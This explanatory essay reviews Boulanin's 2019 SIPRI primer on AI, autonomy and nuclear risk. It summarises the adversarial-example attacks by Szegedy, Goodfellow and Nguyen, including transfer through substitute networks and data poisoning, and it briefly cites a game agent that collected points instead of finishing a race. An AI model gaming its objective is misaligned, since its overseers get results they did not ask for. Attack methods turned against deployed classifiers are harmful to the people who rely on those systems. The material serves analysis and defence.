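# Vincent Boulanin's 2019 introduction to artificial intelligence for arms control and nuclear policy readers

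## What the chapter is and how it explains AI, machine learning and autonomy

"Artificial intelligence: A primer" is the second chapter of Vincent Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), a collection of essays from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In thirteen pages, Boulanin explains to readers without technical training what AI is, how machine learning works and what it means for a machine to be autonomous. In the later chapters, Boulanin and other specialists build on that explanation to examine how these technologies might affect relations between nuclear-armed states.

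Boulanin's background is in political science. He earned his doctorate at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris and joined SIPRI in 2014 to work on emerging military technology. SIPRI now lists him as director of its Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme.

### Origin and readers

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, funded a two-year SIPRI project on machine learning, autonomy and nuclear relations. SIPRI held regional workshops in Stockholm (22–23 May 2018), Beijing and Colombo, and most of the essays in the volume grew out of talks at the Stockholm workshop. The volume's 14 contributors came from Europe, Russia and the United States; two further volumes covered East and South Asia. Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but that 1980 treaty does not cover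 nuclear arms, which left a gap for the project to fill.

The workshops brought AI experts together with people who work on nuclear weapons, and neither group could assume the other knew much about its field. SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, recommended the resulting publication to decision makers in arms control, defence and foreign affairs, to students and to interested members of the public. SIPRI released it just before a 2019 meeting in New York to prepare for the next review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to its launch notice, *Artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2019).

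The primer opens the part of the volume titled "Demystifying artificial intelligence and its military implications". Boulanin argues that science fiction and sensational headlines have given people, including policymakers, a false idea of what AI can do, and that nobody can usefully discuss its risks on that basis. Chapters by two engineers follow: Dimitri Scheftelowitsch, a computer scientist in Dortmund, and Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency.

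The volume uses "nuclear weapon system" to cover warheads, the missiles, aircraft or submarines that carry them, command and control (the people, procedures and equipment that direct the forces and pass on launch orders), and early warning (the radars, satellites and analysts that look for an attack under way). A state has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Strategic stability, in a definition that Boulanin takes from the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig, exists when countries are confident that their adversaries cannot undermine their deterrent. If stability depends on what governments believe, an exaggerated idea of a rival's AI can damage stability even where the AI does not work, so correcting such ideas matters for security as well as education.

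### Artificial intelligence as a moving label

The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the mid-1950s for the science and engineering of intelligent machines. Boulanin treats it as a "catch-all term" for many computational techniques that let computers and robots solve problems only human thinking had solved before. Engineers can add these techniques to almost any other technology, including weapons.

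A definition of AI that depends on what only people could do "before" has to change over time. Boulanin accepts that once a technique is widely used, people stop thinking of it as AI and regard it as ordinary software. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) gives examples in its 2018 introduction for CCW delegates, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. Chess computers were at the forefront of AI research in the 1960s but are now seen as mere programs, and hardly anyone would call an autopilot or tax software intelligent. UNIDIR preferred to define intelligence as a system's ability to find the best course of action towards its goals in a wide range of environments, and to treat it as a matter of degree. That definition doesn't have to change as techniques become familiar. But it doesn't easily fit a program that only sorts photographs, because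 such a program takes no course of action, and programs of this kind are much of what Boulanin has to explain.

Boulanin next distinguishes narrow AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI performs specific tasks, such as recognising faces, translating or playing a game, and is reliable only for the task and setting its makers intended. AGI would match or exceed a person's ability to make sense of the world, and Boulanin regards it as science fiction for the foreseeable future. In the rest of the volume, "AI" means narrow AI. He adds that the field has moved in cycles since the 1950s. A new approach succeeds and attracts money during an "AI summer", then falls short of its promise and loses funding in the "AI winter" that follows. Boulanin was writing during a summer that had begun around 2010 and was driven by machine learning.

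### Learning from data

Programmers of older AI systems wrote the rules by hand. They first had to find out how some part of the world behaves, often with help from physicists, psychologists or linguists, and then turn that knowledge into code. This method fails when nobody can state the rules. Boulanin gives the example of a program that must tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. People can do this at a glance, but the difference is hard to express mathematically. In machine learning, engineers instead supply many correctly labelled pictures, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels.

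This is supervised learning. Boulanin names two other methods without explaining them, so the explanations here draw on UNIDIR. In unsupervised learning, the data have no labels, and the program groups similar items. Applied to a bank's transactions, it can pick out unusual ones that may be fraudulent. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, detects the effect and comes to favour actions that bring it closer to a set goal. DeepMind's program AlphaZero used this method to reach a superhuman standard at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

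Boulanin distrusts the word "learning", which engineers use because it is short and memorable. He writes that machines find statistical relationships in past data, and that this has nothing to do with how people learn. That is perhaps too strong, since he also notes that one of the main techniques drew on knowledge of the brain. But the warning is useful because it reminds readers not to assume that a program that recognises cats understands what a cat is, and to ask which cats were in the pictures it was trained on.

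An artificial neural network, a design inspired by the brain, consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts those strengths. A "deep" network has many layers of units between input and output. When it processes an image, early layers respond to simple features, such as corners and contours, and later layers combine these to detect something as complex as a person.

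Boulanin traces the turning point to a 2006 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, a cognitive psychologist and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and two co-authors. Neural networks had been briefly popular in the 1980s, but by the early 2000s, reportedly, no more than five researchers still specialised in them. Hinton's group returned to the old problem of making them work faster and better, and showed that networks with several layers could be very powerful. Two outside developments then helped the field: graphics chips that happened to suit the calculations, and the growing volume of digital data from the internet and social media. Google and Facebook bought start-ups and hired the few scholars who had stayed in the field. Governments followed, and Boulanin counts 17 countries that announced a national AI policy between 2017 and early 2019, though his list consists of 16 countries and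 the European Union.

Boulanin adds that deep learning had not replaced other approaches, and that many advanced systems still ran on hand-written expert knowledge or older statistical methods. Libratus, which beat leading poker players in 2017, used no machine learning, as Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz point out in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an introduction written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their paper is one of Boulanin's sources on what machine learning is good for: sorting data, predicting behaviour, spotting anomalies such as new malware, and running complex operations more efficiently.

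Boulanin adds the creation of new content to these uses and describes the generative adversarial network, which dates from 2014, in a separate box. Two networks train on the same images. The generator produces variations on them, and the discriminator judges whether each image it receives is genuine. The generator improves until the discriminator can no longer spot the fakes. The method could supply extra training data for other systems, but also forgeries for criminals and propagandists. Boulanin sets all these uses against the technology's dependence on data, its opacity and its tendency to fail on unfamiliar input.

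### Three ways to grade autonomy

Boulanin calls machine learning the enabler of the AI revival and autonomy its by-product. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input. The machine uses sensors to take in its surroundings, a program to process the signals, and actuators, such as motors, to act on the world. Experts disagree about where autonomy begins. Some call a system "automatic" if it steps through a fixed procedure, as a factory robot arm does, "automated" if it follows strict rules, and "autonomous" if it chooses among courses of action. Others see only degrees of complexity. Hagström, in chapter 4 of the volume, regards the difference between automatic and autonomous as mainly semantic.

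Boulanin offers three independent scales without trying to settle the matter. He takes them from *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), an earlier SIPRI study he wrote with his colleague Maaike Verbruggen. The primer has no worked example, but Phalanx, which Hagström's chapter describes, serves well as one. It is a close-in air-defence gun with its own radar to track targets and computer to aim and fire.

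One scale grades systems by the role people play in operating them. A semi-autonomous system does some things by itself under an operator's active control; a human-supervised system runs by itself while an operator watches and can step in; a fully autonomous system has no direct oversight. The Phalanx gun has an automatic mode for threats that arrive too fast for manual control. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe defensive weapons of this kind as working under human supervision, which seems to put Phalanx in the middle grade. But by Hagström's account, the crew exercises the real control before switching the gun on, by following strict procedures and making sure that nothing nearby could be mistaken for an enemy target. An operator too slow to shoot down a missile will probably also be too slow to stop a burst fired by mistake, so the gun is close to fully autonomous for the few seconds of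 an engagement.

Ranking systems by the sophistication of their decision-making gives a different order. Reactive systems follow if–then rules. Deliberative systems use a model of the world to search for a plan that scores well on a measure of success. Learning systems improve with experience. Phalanx computes where a target is and fires at it. Nothing in Hagström's description suggests that it compares plans or improves with practice, so it belongs at or near the bottom of this ranking, even though its aiming calculations need some mathematical model of the surroundings.

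The last scale concerns the number and type of functions that a machine performs by itself. Some functions are operational, such as moving or detecting faults, and others belong to the mission, such as identifying and selecting targets. Phalanx stays at the site it protects and automates only a few functions, but these include opening fire.

The Phalanx gun is unsophisticated, does few things and can kill without a further human decision. A self-driving car with a learned vision system and an attentive driver would be nearly the opposite. Asking which is "more autonomous" combines three questions: how sophisticated the machine is, how many things it does and how far it acts without a human. A rule that restricted only sophisticated machines would not cover Phalanx. For this reason, Boulanin and Verbruggen urged governments in 2017 to discuss autonomy *in* weapon systems and stop treating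 "autonomous weapons" as a general category.

UNIDIR defined autonomy differently, as the freedom a system has in pursuing its goals. It gave the example of a chess grandmaster with tied hands, who has plenty of intelligence but no autonomy. Phalanx is always autonomous under Boulanin's definition, because it always has the ability to act on its own, but under UNIDIR's it is autonomous only when the crew selects automatic mode. UNIDIR's definition has the advantage of making clear that someone decided to give the system autonomy.

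The first reason Boulanin gives for armed forces to want autonomy is speed, which matters most in air defence, air combat and cyber-defence. Autonomous machines also depend less on a constant radio link and need fewer operators. They can keep doing dull, dirty or dangerous work without getting tired, bored, hungry or afraid. They can reach places that are too well defended for crews or too inaccessible for remote control, such as deep water, the Arctic and perhaps outer space. They can also operate in large coordinated groups, or swarms, that individual human controllers could not manage as well.

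Boulanin raises ethical, legal and security concerns about autonomy. He asks how far people should trust a car or a weapon outside direct human control, whom a court should prosecute when one causes harm, and what happens when an enemy hacks the machine or "spoofs" its sensors with false signals. He also expects upheaval inside institutions. In an air force, control would pass from a pilot to a remote operator and then to someone who only supervises a system. Speed is both a benefit and a concern, since Phalanx is useful because it fires before a person could, but this also limits how closely a person can supervise it.

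### Earlier and later versions

Much of the autonomy section draws on earlier SIPRI work. In December 2016, when most CCW states were still unsure what "autonomy" meant, Boulanin wrote a working paper subtitled "A Primer on Autonomy" for SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2016). The 2017 report grew out of the same study, and Boulanin credits that report for the three scales, the distinction between automatic, automated and autonomous, and the discussion of benefits and concerns. One of its eight recommendations to governments was to "demystify" machine learning. When SIPRI announced the report, Boulanin said that machine learning was causing confusion in the debate and that engineers, including civilian roboticists, should take a larger part in it.

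The primer omits some useful material from Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 report. In it, they named two conditions for autonomy: developers must be able to state the task as a mathematical problem with a solution, and they must be able to map or model the operating environment in advance. A changed environment no longer matches the model, which partly explains why narrow systems are brittle, a point the primer mostly just asserts. Boulanin and Verbruggen also listed accuracy among the advantages that military planners expect, but the primer's list omits it.

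Boulanin's introduction is meant to prepare readers for a discussion of nuclear weapons, a narrower purpose than that of two 2018 introductions, one from the UN institute UNIDIR and one from the American think tank CNAS. UNIDIR wanted to give treaty delegates a common starting point and warned that it could offer only a snapshot of a fast-moving field. CNAS wrote for policymakers in Washington, with American competitiveness against China and Russia in mind, and covered AI failures in more depth than Boulanin does. One of its examples is a program for a boat-racing game that circled in mid-course collecting points and never finished the race.

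All three describe the AI of the time as narrow and brittle, but they are not independent sources. Boulanin cites Scharre and Horowitz, and Horowitz wrote a chapter for the SIPRI volume. UNIDIR thanked Scharre in particular for his input, and its paper defines intelligence in nearly the same words as the CNAS text. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman quickly objected, in *Unpriming the pump* (2018), that the UNIDIR paper listed no authors and that the thanks to Scharre suggested a strong presence of CNAS's views.

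Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) reused the primer in the SIPRI project's final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, where they describe the opening section on AI as "largely based on" it. They cut the cats-and-dogs example, the boxes on deep learning and adversarial networks, and the reminder that older methods remain in use. As a result, the section mentions deep learning without defining it. They also treated autonomy as a complex form of automation, taking a position on a question Boulanin had left open in the primer.

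Some of the changes in the 2020 text were corrections. The 2019 primer described the operator of a human-supervised system as someone "who can supervise", which is circular, and the 2020 text changed this to "who can intervene". It also changed the prediction that AGI will remain science fiction to say that this is likely. A new timeline includes a deep learning system's 2012 win in a computer-vision contest, which the primer's history omits.

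The shorter account of Hinton's breakthrough, however, is worse than the original. Boulanin and colleagues credit the breakthrough partly to backpropagation, which traces an error at the output back through the network to find which connections to adjust. But their own timeline puts the wide use of backpropagation in the 1980s. Hinton's group's contribution in 2006 was a fast way to train a many-layered network, one layer at a time.

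The most interesting addition is the claim that machine learning's main strength and main weakness both come from how it handles data. It is good at any task that comes down to finding patterns, from recognising speech to sifting intelligence, but its performance is limited by the examples it trained on. Boulanin and colleagues call machine learning useless for tasks that generate no usable data. A non-specialist can therefore reasonably ask anyone selling a military application where the data will come from.

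The 2020 text generalizes too far in two places. First, data do not have to come from the real world. According to UNIDIR, AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, played 4.9 million games of Go against itself and used no human games. That worked because the rules of Go are fully known. Hagström cautions in the 2019 volume that, for weapons, simulated data can be no broader than the simulation that produced them. Second, the 2020 text attributes opacity to machines learning from statistical relationships, but a statistical model with five weights also finds such relationships, and anyone can read its weights. Opacity comes from the great number of connections in a deep network. Boulanin was more exact in 2019, when he wrote that the black-box problem applies particularly to systems that use deep neural networks.

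## The experiments and audits behind the chapter's three limits

Most of Boulanin's footnotes on the technology's limits cite journalism. He supports data dependence with newspaper and magazine articles, and opacity with a magazine feature, a paper from a Red Cross expert meeting and a law firm's briefing. He cites experiments directly only for brittleness, and those date from 2013 and 2014. The case for these limits is sometimes stronger in the original studies than in the primer, and sometimes weaker.

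### Data dependence

Boulanin argues that a learned system is only as good as its training data. An image-recognition system may need millions of pictures of one type of object, and if those pictures are not representative, the system may do badly on whatever they leave out. He gives the example of facial recognition systems trained mostly on light-skinned men, which are more likely to misidentify women and people with darker skin. He cites a February 2018 *New York Times* article about an audit by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft.

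In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested gender classification rather than identification. The software they tested labels a photographed face male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one existing set of test photographs and 86% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and a dermatologist graded each person's skin on a standard six-point scale. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the share of faces that each product labelled wrongly.

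| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the first column would have thought all three products were fairly accurate. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes. Skin colour alone does not explain the pattern, since Face++ did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men.

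Buolamwini and Gebru also could not show that training data caused the errors, because none of the companies disclosed what data it had used. They tested one rival explanation, that the African portraits were worse photographs. The 437 South African portraits were consistent in lighting and pose, and the same pattern appeared there. Every mistake that Microsoft's product made on those portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the training data might have lacked certain facial shapes or styles of dress and hair. Establishing this would require training the same software on differently composed sets of faces and comparing the results, which an outsider who sees only a product's answers can't do.

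Boulanin's sentence therefore claims more than the study shows about both the task and the cause. The paper mentions earlier research that would have better supported his claim about the task. That research showed that recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and those aged 18 to 30.

In December 2025 the British government published newer evidence on identification, from independent tests of the software that police use to search a national database of custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) identifies the software as a Cognitec product. The National Physical Laboratory ran the tests and measured how often a search wrongly returned a match. Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the rate was 0.04% for white people and at least a hundred times that for Asian people (4.0%) and Black people (5.5%).

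The laboratory found this gap at a lower accuracy setting, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Face-matching software scores the similarity of each pair of faces and reports a match when the score reaches a threshold that people set. A lower threshold produces more leads, including more false ones. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had pressed to keep using the biased system because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias.

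These results support what Boulanin wrote about unequal errors in identification, and they come from a system in daily police use. But the size of the gap depended partly on a choice officials made after the system was trained. Someone who asked only about the training data, as the primer encourages readers to do, would have missed that choice.

### Opacity

Boulanin's argument about opacity starts from the observation that engineers can see a deep network's inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation in between. He infers that they cannot say exactly what the network has learned, and so cannot tell how it will respond to inputs unlike its training data. He concludes that it may fail in ways nobody had thought of, which could be disastrous in a weapon and would also make it hard to decide who was responsible.

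People can sometimes predict what a system will do without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, because they knew from long use what it did. Engineers can similarly learn what a network does by testing it. Suppose they pick 3,000 inputs at random from the conditions in which the network will operate, and it handles all of them correctly. A network that failed on one in every thousand inputs would have only about a 5% chance of passing that test (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The engineers can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 0.1%, even if they don't understand how the network works.

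The calculation requires future inputs to come from the same source as the test inputs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed how badly a network can perform when they don't. One network that read handwritten digits misclassified only 1.64% of test images. It still made no mistakes on its training images after the researchers added random noise with a typical size of 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). But when they instead made changes designed to mislead it, averaging only 0.058, it got every image wrong. Testing it only with random noise would have made it seem very robust.

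Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such misleading images are extremely rare, so they almost never turn up in a test set, yet lie close to practically every ordinary image. If so, testing is a good answer to Boulanin where conditions stay the same and nobody is trying to cause a failure. It is a much weaker answer in war, which is partly why learned systems are hard to certify for military use.

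Opacity does not cause these failures, however, since readable models fail too. Szegedy and colleagues also fooled simple classifiers with no hidden layers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did the same with a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s by adding up weighted pixel values. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although anyone could have read its weights. With a readable model like this, an engineer can calculate the most damaging change exactly from the weights and work out in advance how badly the model might fail. With a deep network, the engineer usually has to search for damaging changes, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none. Opacity makes failures hard to rule out, which is a more defensible claim than the primer's suggestion that systems fail "because" engineers do not fully understand them.

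Interpretability researchers try to remove the opacity by working out what a network computes. An early method was to find the images that most strongly activated a single unit and look for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on digits and found, for example, a unit that responded to a rounded lower stroke. But the images that most strongly activated random combinations of units had just as much in common. They concluded that the meaningful information was spread across a whole layer rather than held in individual units.

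Much of the later research has therefore looked for meaningful combinations of units. By 2025 researchers could identify large numbers of them in language models and trace some of the steps a model took to reach a particular answer. "Black box" is now too strong a term for the most closely studied models. But these traces covered only part of the computation, and explaining how a model handled one input does not provide the guarantee Boulanin seeks about how it will handle an input nobody has tried.

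### Brittleness

Boulanin writes that image-recognition systems find correlations between groups of pixels and lack common sense. He cites Szegedy's study as evidence that changes too small for a person to see can make a system mistake a lion for a car or a building. No lion appears in the study's text or captions. The system labelled all the altered photographs in the main illustration "ostrich", and in another experiment a car detector stopped recognising cars. The lion seems to come from the other experiment Boulanin cites, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), which illustrates Szegedy's finding with a lion that a network labels as a library. The slip does not affect Boulanin's point, because he otherwise describes Szegedy's finding correctly.

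#### The smallest misleading change

Szegedy and colleagues treated the problem as one of optimisation. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f be the network, which gives each image a label. Choose a wrong label l. The task is to find the change r that does the following:

- minimise the size of r
- subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1.

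An exact solution is usually impractical to compute, so the researchers searched for an approximate one. They combined the size of the change and the network's resistance to the wrong label into a single quantity, then minimized it with a standard algorithm. They varied the weight on size to look for the smallest change that still produced the wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied. For AlexNet, then one of the best image classifiers, the average change was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1.

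Some of these altered images also fooled other networks. In one test, Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of digit images. They made misleading images for one and enlarged the changes to a typical size of 0.1. The other network got 43% of these images wrong, against 2.7% for images with random noise of the same size. An attacker might therefore be able to use a substitute network to prepare an attack without getting hold of the real one.

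Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation was that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. For example, a classifier might multiply each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, add up the results and answer "yes" if the score is above zero. An attacker who can shift each input by only 0.01 raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each shift adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, so all 1,000 shifts add 1.0. An image that scored −0.4 now scores 0.6, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

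Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically leaving a combined effect of around 0.03 (the square root of 1,000, times 0.001). This explains why random noise did so little harm in Szegedy's experiment. The attacker's advantage also grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph can have hundreds of thousands.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers design deep networks to behave almost like simple sums because this makes them easier to train. They tested the idea with a shortcut that treats the network as linear around each image and shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the more damaging direction. This takes one quick calculation instead of a long search. One digit-reading network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The shifts were large enough to see, but people could still read the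 digits easily.

#### Confident answers about meaningless images

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the opposite mismatch, images that mean nothing to a person but that a network labels with confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random images, then repeatedly makes slightly altered copies and keeps those the network scores highest for a given label. For a network that read digits, median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, although the images looked nothing like digits.

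A network trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool. Images made of regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 generations. Images evolved pixel by pixel reached a median of only 22% after 20,000, though 45 of the 1,000 categories had an example that scored 99% or more. Boulanin reports only that such images are easy to make and can score over 99%, which is accurate but makes the results for this network sound more uniform than they were.

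Many of the patterned images contained a feature typical of the category. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching. To tell categories apart, a classifier may only need to detect a feature that one category has and the others lack. Nguyen and colleagues found that repeating such a feature many times often raised the network's confidence, and they inferred that networks tend to learn parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects. This helps explain the failures more specifically than Boulanin's remark about correlations between pixels.

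#### Defences and attacks

An obvious defence is to include misleading images in the training data, with the correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the error rate on their quick attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81%. Nguyen and colleagues added a category for meaningless images. The photograph network's median confidence in new meaningless images fell from 88% to 12%, but the digit network was still as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining.

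Developers still use more elaborate versions of this defence, which reduce the problem without eliminating it. Researchers have also found images that mislead newer models that handle both pictures and text. The early experimenters could feed a changed file straight into a network and see how it responded, but an enemy who wanted to fool a military sensor would usually have to change the object or the scene in front of it. The trick would have to work at a distance, in different weather and from a moving viewpoint, and laboratory success rates don't measure how often it would.

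#### Easy questions in 2026

A system can also fail on images that nobody has tampered with. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models from leading AI companies on 544 questions that most people would find easy. For one question, a model had to count how many of the front mugs in a group of coffee mugs had no steam rising from them. For another, it had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models of the same generation had helped to make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

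The Google researchers arranged the questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the average for those five fell to 86%. For weaker models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was as large as 80 percentage points.

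Some of that fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The stricter score is still useful because it is closer to what matters to someone who relies on a system all day. People are not perfectly consistent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave volunteers short everyday puzzles, such as where Chicago is in relation to someone who was facing it and then turned right. When it repeated questions that a volunteer had got wrong, the second answers matched the first only moderately well.

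Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Boulanin took his examples of brittleness from computer vision, where models were still comparatively weak seven years later. But the best models of 2026 fail only occasionally on questions about pictures, whereas Szegedy's networks failed on every image that the experimenters altered.

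The test is weak evidence of how often any model fails in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. It is even weaker evidence about military equipment. The questions are single exchanges with general-purpose commercial models working without outside tools, while a target-recognition system may process only infrared or radar images and do one job. Such a system could be much more or much less reliable at its own task than a chatbot. To find out, its buyers would have to test it on images from its own sensors, under the conditions they planned to use it in, and let a capable opponent try to fool it.

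## Why the limits matter for nuclear weapons, from reasoning and past cases

Boulanin mentions nuclear weapons only in the last paragraph of the primer, where he introduces the chapters that follow. His warning that opaque systems "could have dramatic consequences" in weapons applies to conventional weapons as much as to nuclear ones. Readers have to piece together the nuclear argument from later chapters, mainly Hagström's on military systems and Boulanin's own chapter 6.

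### Scarce data and proof of safety

Hagström finds that machine learning adds little where engineers can write good equations, as they can for the forces on an aircraft. Elsewhere it needs plenty of data, but there is often none for a new weapon because nobody has used it yet and realistic experiments may be impractical. Nuclear war is an extreme case of this shortage, though Hagström does not discuss it.

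Armed forces also have to certify a weapon before they field it. Hagström suggests that the difficulty of verifying "black box" systems was a likely reason machine learning was still uncommon in weapons in 2019. The laws of war require commanders to direct force at military targets and take precautions, which they can't do without knowing how a weapon will behave after launch.

An enemy makes this harder, because an opponent who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it. Hagström therefore wants behaviour that the commander can predict but the enemy can't. This is possible if the commander knows something the enemy doesn't. But keeping a learned system secret protects it only partly, since images made to mislead one network can also fool another.

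### Early warning, command and control, and delivery

In chapter 6, Boulanin asks what machine learning and autonomy could change in each part of a nuclear force. He expects slow adoption, noting that the American military was still using eight-inch floppy disks to coordinate its nuclear forces.

Boulanin saw the most promise in early warning and intelligence. A surveillance drone could recognise unusual troop movements by itself, and software could search reports from many sources for signs that a rival was preparing to use nuclear weapons. Commanders would have a better picture and perhaps more time. Autonomous vessels could also hunt for the submarines that many states rely on for a second strike. Some experts thought that large numbers of cheap vessels would make these submarines easy to find. Others replied that few of the sensors could detect a deeply submerged submarine, and that submarines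 patrol vast areas. Boulanin concluded that a revolution in submarine hunting would need major advances in power supplies, communications and sensors, though the vessels could already help watch narrow passages.

He gives two reasons why machine learning was unlikely to transform command and control soon:

- These systems were already highly automated.
- Learned algorithms were too unpredictable for a task where mistakes could be so costly.

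Boulanin adds that ordinary rule-based software could automate command further, but that nuclear-armed states seemed to agree not to do so. On this account, people kept the launch decision both because the technology was limited and because governments wanted them to. More reliable AI would remove a technical obstacle but leave that political choice in place.

Machine learning could help the missiles and aircraft that deliver nuclear weapons to navigate and resist jamming. Ballistic missiles already guide themselves after launch, so the larger change from autonomy would come from uncrewed craft that can stay out for long periods and, unlike a missile, come back. Russia was developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres. It has to be autonomous largely because remote control works poorly under water. The United States was building a bomber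 that could reportedly fly without a crew, but Boulanin found it hard to imagine the US government using it that way with nuclear weapons on board.

He saw no revolution in nuclear strategy coming, for three reasons:

- The technology was too immature to be safe and reliable.
- Even a safe version would not yet let one state credibly threaten another's second-strike capability.
- An opponent could respond with countermeasures, such as jamming, false sensor signals or corrupted training data.

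The first two could stop being true as AI and sensors improve. Countermeasures are a more lasting obstacle, but they take time to develop, and a state that had fallen behind might feel exposed in the meantime.

Boulanin considers opaque algorithms too risky for command systems, yet he suggests that in early warning they could help to identify an attack "more quickly and reliably". A leader deciding whether to launch would depend on that identification. Keeping opaque algorithms out of command systems therefore solves only part of the problem if nobody can explain why the early-warning software reported an attack.

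### How often would an alarm be real?

The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate a difficulty that any warning system faces. Suppose that a system examines a million events, such as flashes of heat or radar tracks, and that only one is a nuclear attack. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless events. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms (999,999 × 0.001) and, on average, 0.99 real ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

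0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.

The system classifies 99.9% of all events correctly, but almost every alarm is false. The next table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| The system detects every attack | 0.1% |
| False alarms fall tenfold, to 0.01% | 1% |
| Two independent systems must both raise an alarm | 50% |
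| One event in a thousand is an attack | 50% |

Improving detection makes little difference. Adding a second system helps enormously, but only if the two systems make their mistakes independently, and two networks trained on similar data may well misclassify the same event. The last row could represent a severe crisis, when an attack is more likely. Officers would then have better grounds for believing an alarm, but half the alarms would still be false, and leaders would be more willing to act on them.

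Engineers can test for false alarms because harmless events are plentiful, although tests on ordinary days may miss the unusual conditions that cause them. They can't check the 99% detection rate the same way, because no state has ever carried out a nuclear missile attack, so there are no real examples to train or test on. Missile tests and space launches provide data on what a rocket looks like to sensors, but not on what hundreds would look like while an enemy was jamming radars and attacking satellites. Engineers have to simulate that, and the simulations reflect their own guesses about how an enemy would attack.

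### False alarms and the Dead Hand

In chapter 5 of the volume, John Borrie of UNIDIR describes how both superpowers automated parts of their nuclear forces during the Cold War. They wanted to be able to launch on warning, before incoming missiles destroyed their own, and people alone could not have gathered and passed on the information fast enough. Borrie finds that both also recognised the limits of automation and generally left assessment and decisions to people.

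Boulanin's three examples of false alarms have different causes. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), and the warning system reported an attack. Staff discovered the mistake by checking a separate radar system. In June 1980, NORAD officers telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night to report 220 incoming Soviet missiles. They soon called back to say there were 2,200. He learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Technicians later traced it to a faulty chip that cost less than a dollar.

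The best-known case came in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming missiles from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report because the system was new and he didn't see why the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had misidentified a reflection off clouds as missile exhaust.

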